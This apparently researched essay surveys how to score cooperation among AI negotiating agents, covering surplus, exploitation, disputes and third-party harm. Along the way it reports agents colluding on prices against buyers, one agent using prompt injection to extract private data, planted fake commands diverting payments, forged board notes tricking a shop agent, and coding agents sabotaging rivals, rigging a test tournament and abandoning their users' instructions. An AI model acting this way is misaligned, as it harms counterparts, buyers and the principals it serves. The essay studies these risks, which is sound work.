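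Language models sometimes try to accept bad deals. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents bargain over one good, with each agent told its own cost or value. In 8.9% of negotiations where the agents knew nothing about their counterpart's figure, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer that would have left it worse off than no trade. The rate fell to 5.6% when the agents also learned that a mutually beneficial price existed, and to zero when they saw both figures. If a seller with a cost of 60 accepts 55 from a buyer who values the good at 100, the seller loses 5, but the deal still creates a joint surplus of 40. Joint surplus therefore doesn't reveal this error either, unless the researcher also checks that each side did at least as well as it would have without a deal.

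Completion is a reasonable stand-in for surplus when price is the only issue, every negotiation has a possible gain and no outsider is affected. Every deal then realises the whole surplus and every failure realises none, so the completion rate equals the average share of surplus realised. Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining test meets these conditions, because it uses only pairs of costs and values that allow a profitable deal. It therefore can't show whether an agent would walk away when no profitable deal is possible.

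### What to do with failed negotiations

Researchers who study human bargaining call a failed negotiation an impasse. Tripp and Sondak (1992), in *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*, assessed impasse rates and Pareto efficiency as outcome measures for experiments. Both are worth reporting, because if a researcher drops impasses and averages the efficiency of the remaining agreements, an agent that closes only the easiest deals will score highly. Counting an impasse as zero avoids this but merges two failings. An agent that reaches fully efficient agreements in 80% of negotiations and none in the rest averages 80%, and so does one that always agrees but realises only 80% of the surplus. The average therefore doesn't show whether an agent needs to learn when to settle or how to look for better terms.

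Erdogan and colleagues report their bargaining results both ways, using a score that is 1 when the parties split the surplus equally and 0 when one side takes everything or they fail to agree. In negotiations of up to six messages between copies of Grok 4.7, revealing the exact cost and value raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100%. The average score among agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. With impasses counted as zero, the overall score fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Someone who looked only at completed deals would have concluded that the extra information had helped. (How the parties divide a surplus is a separate criterion, which bears on exploitation.)

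The share of surplus realised is also undefined for negotiations with nothing to gain, because the best outcome is no deal and the denominator of the formula is zero. A study that averages this share over negotiations therefore has to leave out every case in which walking away was right. One remedy is to add up the surplus over all negotiations before dividing. In the example above, the agent that closed everything would get 2,200/2,800, or 79%, and the more selective one 90%. Another remedy is to report separately how often each agent refuses deals that it should refuse.

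### Measuring gains when values are private

Normally only the buyer knows their reservation value, and sometimes even the buyer doesn't. Researchers can get around this by assigning the values themselves. They tell the seller's agent that the good costs 60 and the buyer's agent that it is worth 100, and can then calculate the best possible outcome exactly. This measure is highly reliable, but it doesn't test how well an agent discovers what its principal wants. It can also be misleading when an agent pursues something besides the assigned values. A seller's agent that accepts a lower price to keep a customer may be serving its principal well, but its measured gain will be lower.

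Asking people to rank the possible outcomes brings in their real preferences. Anthropic did this in a book market described in *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Each person's Claude agent then pitched and haggled with other people's agents on a trading floor. The participants also ranked 10 books, so Anthropic could compare each person's ranking with the one their agent would have given.

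The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent typically got about 27 right, whereas guessing would have got about 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. It also found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their principals. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, give the size of the shortfall. The 201 participants ended up at 0.55 by their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable, and imprecise representation of their preferences accounted for 85% of the gap. That is about 0.29 of the 0.34, which leaves only 0.05 for everything else, including any failure to cooperate. (Dividing 0.55 by 0.89 would not give the share of surplus realised, because that formula also subtracts what people would have had without trading.)

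Project Swap is therefore a clear case of criterion contamination. An agent whose principal described their tastes well could get them a better book than an equally cooperative agent whose principal said little. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent may miss what its principal wants because the principal can't state their preferences fully, or because the agent misunderstands what they did state. They expect better models to reduce misunderstandings, but the first problem may persist. If they are right, more capable agents won't remove all of this contamination. It should matter less in simple sales. An agent selling a house mostly needs to know how its principal weighs price against speed, which is far less than an agent buying one needs to know.

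Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. These re-runs are a better basis for comparing agents because the people and books stay the same while the model changes. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The outcomes therefore depend partly on the model, though the reason could be bargaining skill as easily as willingness to cooperate.

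Rankings show that a person prefers one book to another but not by how much, so a researcher who adds up ranks across people has to assume that a step up the list is worth the same to everyone. The principal's later choices can supply some of the missing information. If people return the goods, resell them or refuse to buy again on the same terms, the deal was probably worth less to them than the agent thought. These choices are more informative than an opinion because people have to give something up to make them. But people also keep things they dislike because returning them is a nuisance. And later choices reveal nothing directly about the trades that an agent missed, so they can't provide the denominator of the formula.

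### More information can mean less surplus

Assigned values make clear what each agent should want, but the surplus still depends on what the agents know about one another. Erdogan and colleagues tested this by changing the information agents had while keeping the markets, models and rules the same. They used ten models, usually with copies of the same model on all sides, and told every agent to maximise its own gain.

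Their largest effects came from a double auction, in which three buyers and three sellers each try to trade one unit. All six name a price at the same time and can't revise it. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Working down from the first pair, each trades at the midpoint of its two prices, until a bid is lower than the asking price and trading stops. With coarse information, an agent knows its own cost or value and how the others rank, such as which buyer values the good most. With full information, it also knows everyone's exact figures. The table gives the share of available surplus realised by five of the ten models.

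| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Information can destroy a trade. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and a seller's cost is 50. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 80 and the seller ask 60, and they trade at 70. If both know both figures, the buyer may bid 55, knowing the seller would still profit, and the seller may ask 85, knowing the buyer would still gain. The bid is then below the ask, so they don't trade and lose the whole surplus of 40. Something like this happened in the experiment. Full information led sellers running on every model to ask for more above their costs, and buyers running on nine of the ten models to bid further below their values. For GPT-5.1, Grok 4.7 and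 Claude Opus 5.5, the auction still paired buyers and sellers who could have realised more than 99% of the surplus, but many pairs failed to trade because the bid was below the ask.

Claude Sonnet 5 has the lowest figure in the first column and the highest in the second. Across these five models, the two columns are almost uncorrelated. A cooperation score that perfectly predicted surplus under full information would therefore be almost useless for predicting surplus under coarse information, even though the models and markets are the same.

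The effect of information varies too. Erdogan and colleagues also had agents barter two kinds of goods. Agents with full information knew their counterpart's exact values, while those with coarse information knew only which good it preferred. Going from coarse to full information reduced the share that GPT-6 Sol realised from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, which allowed many more possible trades, full information helped nine of the ten models and made little difference to GPT-6 Sol. Longer conversations partly made up for missing information. When the limit rose from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points if the agents began with no information about each other's values, but only 2.8 if they began with full information.

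### The rules of the market

Market rules can reduce surplus even if every agent behaves sensibly. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so a bidder profits only by bidding less than the prize is worth to it. Suppose one agent values a job at 100 and bids 60, while another values it at 80 and bids 65. The second agent wins, and the surplus is 80 instead of 100. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), which studies markets where AI agents bid to answer users' requests, gives a worst-case loss of 1/e, or about 37% of the total value. This bound covers all possible distributions of values, so typical losses may be far smaller.

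Rules also affect how much difference a better agent makes. Chen and colleagues simulated a prediction market in which Claude Sonnet or Claude Haiku 4.5 traded for each principal, while a monitor supplied news. When the market paid the monitor for new evidence, principals with Sonnet earned 12.5 more per episode than those with Haiku, give or take 2.6. When it paid the monitor for every report, including repeats, the difference was only 2.9, give or take 3.9. These figures measure individual profits and are rough because they come from six simulated worlds. But Chen and colleagues' general point, that a return depends on both the agent and the market, applies equally to joint surplus.

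The danger is greatest when agents work in different markets. Suppose a company used Claude Opus 5.5 in auctions with full information and Claude Sonnet 5 in auctions with coarse information. On Erdogan and colleagues' figures, it would record surplus shares of 64.1% for Opus and 93.6% for Sonnet, and might conclude that Opus was much less cooperative. With the models swapped, it would record 94.6% for Opus and 92.0% for Sonnet.

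Full information may expose disposition instead of obscuring it. A model that knows how much it can probably get, and asks for all of it, may be showing how grasping it is. The results give this some support, since Sonnet had the same opportunity as Opus and lost far less surplus. However, the agents were instructed to maximise their own gains, so a high asking price may reflect obedience combined with a bad guess about the other side. Erdogan and colleagues also counted counteroffers in the barter game that raised the proposer's gain while reducing the total. GPT-6 Luna made more of these with full information, yet it realised more surplus (79.0% compared with 68.9%), so the surplus alone would not have revealed the harder bargaining.

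Disposition can still affect results. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents achieved better outcomes in MIT's competition for negotiating agents. To test whether a cooperation score predicts joint surplus, a researcher should therefore put all the agents in the same markets, vary how much they know about one another, and calculate a separate validity coefficient for each level of information. The test should include some negotiations in which the right result is no deal.

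## The case for counting exploitation and disputes

Joint surplus leaves out how the parties divide their gains. In Deal A, the fast delivery at a price of 115, the seller keeps 45 of the surplus of 50. The buyer gains only 5, compared with 20 in Deal B, so it would rather deal with the agent that creates the smaller surplus. People will want a cooperation score partly to decide whether to deal with somebody else's agent. An agent that creates large gains but keeps nine tenths of them has not cooperated in the sense that matters to these people, and they may choose a different agent next time.

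They would want the score to predict freedom from exploitation, which means gaining at a counterpart's expense through deception or through the counterpart's weakness or error. The buyer in Deal A is better off than with no deal, so the seller gains at the buyer's expense only relative to better terms that the buyer should have had. A researcher has to specify those terms before counting cases of exploitation.

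### Benchmarks for a fair price

Suppose other sellers offer the same fast delivery for 100, but the buyer's agent has not found them. The table compares Deal A's price of 115 with four possible benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Price | Excess in Deal A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the joint surplus | 95 | 20 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 85 | 30 |
| Market price | 100 | 15 |
| Most that a fully informed buyer would pay | 100 | 15 |

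An equal split sets the price at 95, halfway between the seller's cost of 70 and the buyer's value of 120. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would have if the talks failed. Here the buyer could turn to a rival and gain 20, so at a price p its extra gain from this seller is (120 − p) − 20, or 100 − p. The seller's gain is p − 70. The product (100 − p)(p − 70) is largest at a price of 85. Without the rivals, the product would be (120 − p)(p − 70), which is largest at 95, the same price as an equal split.

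Both benchmarks depend on private values and rise with the buyer's need. If a breakdown made the delivery worth 180 to the buyer and left it no time to look elsewhere, both would give a price of 125. Deal A's 115 would then count as generous, though many people would call it taking advantage of an emergency. The market price would stay at 100 and is easier to find. But custom work has no market price, and if every seller's agent overcharges, comparing one with the rest won't show the overcharging.

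A fully informed buyer would also refuse to pay more than 100, because it would know about the rivals. The most it would pay differs from the market price when the missing facts concern the goods. If the seller knew that the fast delivery it was selling would come late and be worth only 90 to the buyer, a price of 100 would match the market but leave the buyer 10 worse off than with no deal. Researchers can test this benchmark fairly directly with AI agents by showing a fresh copy of the buyer's agent the final terms and the hidden facts, then seeing whether it still accepts. This is harder with a human negotiator, who would remember the first deal and might want to defend it.

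A loss against any of these benchmarks isn't necessarily exploitation. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically costs $1,000. The buyer's agent agreed to pay $900, a discount that the buyer would presumably have refused. If the seller's agent couldn't have known about the $500 limit, it did nothing wrong, and the fault lies with the buyer's agent.

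### Loyalty to the principal

The seller in Deal A could defend its agent on similar grounds. The agent works for the seller, the buyer has its own agent, and the seller wanted its agent to get 115 for something that costs 70. A criterion that penalises every large share favours agents that give away their principals' money.

AI companies are still working out what their agents owe to each side. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report, Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers protect a client's interests while keeping the outcome fair. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the same problem as being loyal to a client without overriding the counterpart's interests. In Anthropic's book market, 凤凰网 reports, agents told to be tough and ruthless got slightly better results for their principals. Some of the more cooperative agents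 knowingly took books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Whether this was disloyal depends on what the principals wanted. Anthropic has reportedly considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules, which would at least let researchers check the agent's concessions against its instructions.

The objection is right that the size of a share is poor evidence of misconduct. The copies of Grok 4.7 that split the surplus unequally in Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining test could see each other's exact figures, so neither could have misled the other about them. An agent's share also depends on its principal's instructions. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the level of patience set in an agent's prompt accounted for 90% of the explained variance in how the parties divided the surplus. A company that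 tells its agent to wait for a better offer will get a larger share, but that share is weak evidence of whether the agent is cooperative.

But loyalty doesn't excuse every way of getting a large share. The seller's agent could arrive at 115 in several ways:

- It asks for 115 and holds out until the buyer agrees.
- It falsely claims that nobody else can deliver in time.
- It notices that the buyer's agent has misread the price list and accepts the mistaken offer.
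- It agrees on 95, then refuses to ship unless the buyer pays another 20.

Only the hard bargaining in the first case follows from loyalty. The other cases involve deception, exploiting an error, and breach of contract. A seller has no right to lie to a buyer or break a contract, so it can't give that right to an agent. Similarly, lawyers owe loyalty to their clients but may not lie to the other side about material facts. A defensible criterion would therefore count a deal as exploitative only if the agent used improper means to make the counterpart do worse than the benchmark.

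Judging the means can be difficult. Most people wouldn't expect a seller to mention that its rivals are cheaper, even though the buyer would want to know. In one negotiation from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller's agent that would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95, about 51% more, as a "fair price". The study treats this as misleading, but it could also pass for ordinary sales talk. Other tactics are easier to judge. 凤凰网 describes more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran over matters such as job contracts and leases. In one of them, an agent tried to make its counterpart reveal private information by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message that the other model might obey.

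If developers reward agents only for what they gain, the agents may use worse means to get it. When *Used Car Salesbots?* trained agents to get more out of bargaining, they became stronger negotiators but less honest. Training buyers and sellers together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured sellers, rather than to a fair middle price, and left the two sides with less in total than the untrained agents had achieved. Judging agents by gains alone can also hide misconduct. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 models as negotiators, GLM-5.1 had the best surplus in the deals it closed but committed violations that the benchmark classes as critical.

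### What happens when one agent is weaker

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models haggle over electronic devices, vehicles and real estate. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. At that lowest budget, the right result was no deal.

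For each pairing of interest, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal to see what a weak agent costs its principal. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. The table shows five of the seven pairings.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Average price against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
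| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Weak buyers paid 1% or 2% more, while weak sellers accepted 7% to 14% less. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' figure as a loss of earnings, but it is a fall in price, so the percentage loss of profit must be larger. For example, if a seller's cost is 80 and a weak agent gets 86 when a strong agent would get 100, the price falls by 14% but the profit falls by 70%. The averages are also all above $1.2 million, so they mostly reflect expensive items, and a phone sold at a terrible price would hardly affect them.

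These results show that strong agents gain from weak ones, but not that they treat them any worse. With the same goal and instructions, the DeepSeek-R1 buyer got a discount of about 6% from a copy of itself and 17% from GPT-3.5. If a researcher measured exploitation by the discount, the same agent would seem fair or exploitative depending on the seller.

The conversations are more informative because some show how a buyer lost money. The buyers had instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked early on. Sellers then matched their offers to that figure even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers accepted although they knew the retail price. This meets both conditions for exploitation, since the buyer paid more than the market price and the seller took advantage of an obvious mistake.

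These models are all old, and newer ones make fewer gross errors. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that left their own side worse off in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.0% to 0.6% for mid-tier and flagship models. The problem may persist where people use cheap models to negotiate with companies that can afford better ones.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested manipulation in a simulated market they built at Microsoft. Assistant agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor on behalf of customers, and service agents answered for the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gained only if the business supplied everything on the order, and the gain was the order's value minus its price.

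The researchers gave some businesses dishonest descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews, false alarms about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or commands that looked like system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, but GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable to several of them, and the planted commands often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Because the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, the experiment measures how easily an assistant can be cheated, not which models would cheat. A low rate of payments to dishonest businesses can also be misleading, since Qwen3-14B made few of them only because it had trouble paying anyone.

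The assistants also had a weakness that a business could exploit without lying. They chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. A business that knew this could answer quickly, which is good service, but also charge more because the customer's agent wouldn't compare prices. Bansal and colleagues didn't test whether businesses would do this, since the agents in their market didn't learn from earlier sales.

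An agent may leave such weaknesses alone because it is honest or because it doesn't know how to use them. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models could mostly work out what a counterpart wanted but failed to use that knowledge over several rounds of bargaining. A low rate of exploitation among such agents is partly due to incompetence. A cooperation score that predicts this rate well today could stop doing so once agents become better strategists, even if their willingness to exploit others stays the same.

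### Generous agents and easy victims

If a criterion counts only the harm an agent does to its counterparts, an agent that gives them whatever they ask for will rate as the safest. Anthropic's *Project Vend* put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in the company's office. Customers persuaded it to issue many discount codes and give away items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed, but did not reliably learn from such mistakes.

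Anthropic later added a second agent as manager, after which the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. This made the shop harder to exploit without making it less honest, but it could still be exploited. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the experiment to the *Wall Street Journal*, where nearly 70 journalists had access to the agent, Claudius. They twice persuaded it to cut all prices to zero, the second time by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended its manager's authority. Claudius ended more than $1,000 in the red.

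In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that keeps cooperating with a partner who always defects has a cooperation rate of 100% and earns nothing. A high score based on counting cooperative moves could therefore predict both that an agent will rarely exploit others and that others will often exploit it. *TERMS-Bench* found a similar tendency in negotiation, where signs of warmth from a counterpart led models to concede too much.

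Researchers should therefore record how much an agent exploits its counterparts separately from how much it lets them exploit its principal. Suppose an agent takes 20 more than the benchmark from every weak counterpart and gets 20 less from every strong one. If it meets equal numbers of each, its average deviation is zero, the same as that of an agent that always settles at the benchmark, even though it has exploited half of its counterparts and let the other half exploit its principal.

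### Why few disputes can be a bad sign

Measuring exploitation requires a benchmark and often some private information, so companies will be tempted to count disputes instead. Marketplaces already record complaints and refund claims. Disputes also reveal problems that arise after the parties agree, such as late delivery or a refusal to pay, which a surplus calculated from the agreed terms would not reflect.

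However, only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most of the rest drop out at the early stages, according to *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980). People must first notice that an experience has injured them (naming), then hold someone else responsible (blaming), and then ask that person or organisation for a remedy (claiming). The claim becomes a dispute only when the other side rejects at least part of it, which it can do by stalling or offering a compromise. Shipyard workers who installed insulation, for example, took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they began to see this as a problem.

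Before complaining, the buyer in Deal A would have to discover that others charge 100. It might blame its own agent for not checking other sellers. Even if it complained to the seller, the seller could avoid a dispute by refunding the difference. People who deal through agents may be especially slow to notice a loss, because they weren't present at the negotiation. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker agents in Project Deal got worse prices without noticing.

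An agent that exploits more can have fewer disputes if its counterparts don't notice. Suppose two selling agents each handle 1,000 deals. Agent X exploits few of its counterparts, but does so clumsily. Agent Y exploits many, but hides the evidence well or picks counterparts who are unlikely to check.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitative deals | 40 | 200 |
| Counterpart notices | 20 (50%) | 10 (5%) |
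| Counterpart blames the agent and makes a claim | 10 (50%) | 5 (50%) |
| Agent rejects the claim, so there is a dispute | 8 (80%) | 4 (80%) |

Agent Y exploits five times as many counterparts as Agent X but has half as many disputes. It will have fewer disputes than Agent X as long as its counterparts notice less than 10% of the exploitation. If a cooperation score correctly rated X above Y, a validation study that used disputes as its criterion would count this against the score.

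The example oversimplifies by treating the stages as a fixed sequence with known rates. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that apply or cite Felstiner and colleagues' framework, found that the institutional, political, cultural and legal setting strongly influences which problems become disputes. For AI agents, that setting includes the marketplace. A marketplace with a simple complaint form will probably record more disputes than one that hides the form, even if their agents behave identically, so dispute rates from different marketplaces are not comparable.

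Missing feedback can be informative. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, studied eBay, where many dissatisfied buyers left no feedback. A seller's usual rating was the share of positive ratings among those that buyers left. Nosko and Tadelis instead divided the positive ratings by all the seller's transactions, so that missing ratings lowered the score. Suppose two sellers each have 90 positive ratings and 1 negative, but one made 100 sales and the other 180. The usual rating is 99% for both, while the alternative gives 90% and 50%. Buyers who had dealt with sellers that scored well on the alternative measure were more likely to return to eBay, so the missing ratings did contain information about quality. They are still an ambiguous signal, because satisfied buyers often don't leave a rating either.

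Neither method helps when the counterpart is unaware of the harm. A buyer who doesn't know about the lower price may leave a glowing review. Surveys can find people who had a grievance and never complained, but Fitzgerald and Dickins point out in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* that injuries nobody perceived cannot be recorded.

A better approach is to look for the harm directly. Felstiner and colleagues suggested that researchers could identify house buyers with unfair loans by reading the loan documents, whether or not the buyers had complained. AI agents make this easier because they can keep a full transcript of every negotiation. If auditors read a random 100 of each agent's undisputed deals in the example, they should find about 3 exploitative ones for Agent X and about 20 for Agent Y. But they would need more information than the transcripts contain, because an auditor who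 doesn't know about the rivals wouldn't recognize a false claim that nobody else can deliver in time.

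## The case for counting harm to people outside the deal

The neighbour would lose 30 from the fast delivery even if auditors read every message in the negotiation and found no lies, mistakes or broken promises. If the agents split the surplus equally, at a price of 95, each party gains 25, compared with 20 in Deal B (the standard delivery at a price of 80), and neither has any reason to complain. This deal would score at least as well as Deal B on every criterion so far.

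Counting the neighbour's loss reverses the ranking. At any price, the fast delivery has a joint surplus of 50 and the standard delivery has 40. Subtracting third-party harm gives the net surplus, which is 20 for the fast delivery and 40 for the standard one.

On this view, any outcome measured only among the participants is deficient. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) makes the general point that even agents that optimise correctly may affect others through channels that nobody prices or governs. For a cooperation score, this is the kind of deficiency that Brogden and Taylor considered most serious, because agents good at working together can also work together against everyone else. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, warns of this in its impact statement and gives collusion as an example.

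### Two sellers and ten buyers

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes collusion as some agents coordinating to advance their own interests at the expense of others. In the standard case, sellers keep prices high instead of competing. Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost 60 per unit to supply, and ten buyers want one each. Six would pay up to 100 and the other four up to 80. Each seller can charge 75 or 95, and if their prices differ, everyone buys from the cheaper one.

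| | Both charge 75 | Both charge 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | 10 | 6 |
| Sellers' joint profit | 150 | 210 |
| Buyers' total gain | 170 | 30 |
| Total for everyone | 320 | 240 |

When both sellers raise their prices from 75 to 95, they gain 60 together and the buyers lose 140. The net loss of 80 comes from the four sales that no longer happen, each of which was worth 20.

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If both charge 95, each earns 105, and if both charge 75, each earns 75. A seller that charges 75 while the other charges 95 makes all ten sales and earns 150, leaving the other with nothing. Charging 95 is therefore the cooperative move, and a researcher who looked only at the two players' payoffs would count it toward an agent's cooperation rate.

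### What happens when agents set prices

The first evidence that software could do this by itself came from much simpler programs. Calvano and colleagues (2020) ran a simulated market with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which prices are profitable. As Lee recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the programs learned to charge more than competitive prices, punish a rival that undercut them, and then return to the high price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models don't need that long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although the agents couldn't communicate and nobody had mentioned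 coordination. The agents' written plans included concerns about price wars, and innocuous changes to the prompt affected how high prices rose.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three sellers, each with a cost of 10. In each of ten rounds, the sellers posted prices and could send each other short messages, and the lowest price won the sale. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or if the winning price stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt added advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave the sellers a patient personality. Even a difference as large as none against three would arise by chance about one time in six. The rule is also looser than the researchers' own formal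 definition of tacit collusion, which requires that sellers earn more than they would under competition and that none could profit by deviating. A rise in prices from 10 to 12 would satisfy the rule even if neither condition held.

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost competed on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers of identical goods would also end up at the same price if they competed hard. Anthropic describes the result as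 collusion but gives no figures for how far prices rose or how much buyers lost.

Lee's experiment does measure the buyers' loss. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating, and each combination of models played 20 times. The models were the cheapest from four providers, with reasoning at its lowest setting: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee measured the sellers' success with a collusion index:

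index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The sellers' index is 0 if they earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a perfect cartel. The buyers' index is 1 at the competitive price and 0 at the cartel's price. If competition gave way to a cartel, the sellers would gain about 0.48 per period, in the model's units, and the buyers would lose about 0.66.

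| Sellers | Collusion index | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The GPT sellers' prices usually drifted so high that many buyers gave up. The sellers earned less than they would have under competition, and the buyers did worse than they would have under a cartel. A researcher therefore can't infer the harm to outsiders from the participants' gains and has to measure it directly. The agents' own descriptions are also unreliable. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze at 3.00, far above the cartel's best price of 2.05, and each seller made less than half of its competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

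Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that it also depends on how a company sets the agent up. They used a market in which the cheapest seller takes every sale, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and posted a new price every period kept prices well above cost. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and revised their plans every 25 periods ended up with prices close to cost. The findings are compatible, since Lee kept the set-up fixed and changed the model. But a model's cooperation score can predict the harm to buyers only if we know how the model is set up in the market.

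Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal implications. The word hardly matters for a criterion of harm, because buyers lose the same amount whether or not the sellers agreed on anything. Judging pricing agents by the sellers' gains can increase that harm. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents colluded more stably after researchers optimised their prompts for profit, and that they continued to collude in markets with different demand.

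### Truces and alliances

Agents can also settle conflicts with each other at the expense of the people they work for. In another of its experiments, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. All the models tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and turned to sabotage. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

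Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a resolution. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Judged only by peace among the agents, Mythos 5 would have an almost perfect record.

Some truces served the users better than others. Only one language could win, so at least two of the three assignments had to fail whatever the agents did. In many truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which left the work unfinished but let people choose. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents instead settled the dispute among themselves by holding a tournament to see which version ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then accepted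 the result and abandoned their users' instructions. There is no evidence that the users would have accepted a contest on those terms.

An alliance between some of the agents can also shut out another. Huang and colleagues had three agents queue for one processor. Each agent's job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, so the three jobs needed 30 hours in total, but only 20 were affordable. After finishing a stage, an agent could move one of the others to the front of the queue. When this favour was free, the first and third agents tended to help each other. They alternated turns, used up all 20 hours and finished their jobs, while the second never got a turn. When each favour cost $80, the alliance was only temporary and fewer runs ended this way.

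The alliance raised the number of finished jobs from none to two. Without any favours, the three agents would have completed their first stages in 18 hours, and none could have completed a second. But the alliance also looks like a plain case of third-party harm, so whether it was good cooperation depends on how much the second agent's loss counts against the two finished jobs.

### Who counts as a third party

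Whether the buyers in the pricing example are outsiders depends on which interaction a researcher is judging. They are parties to the sales, so joint surplus already includes their losses if the researcher is judging a seller's dealings with buyers. But they are not parties to the understanding between the two sellers, so joint surplus leaves out their losses if the researcher is judging how the sellers deal with each other.

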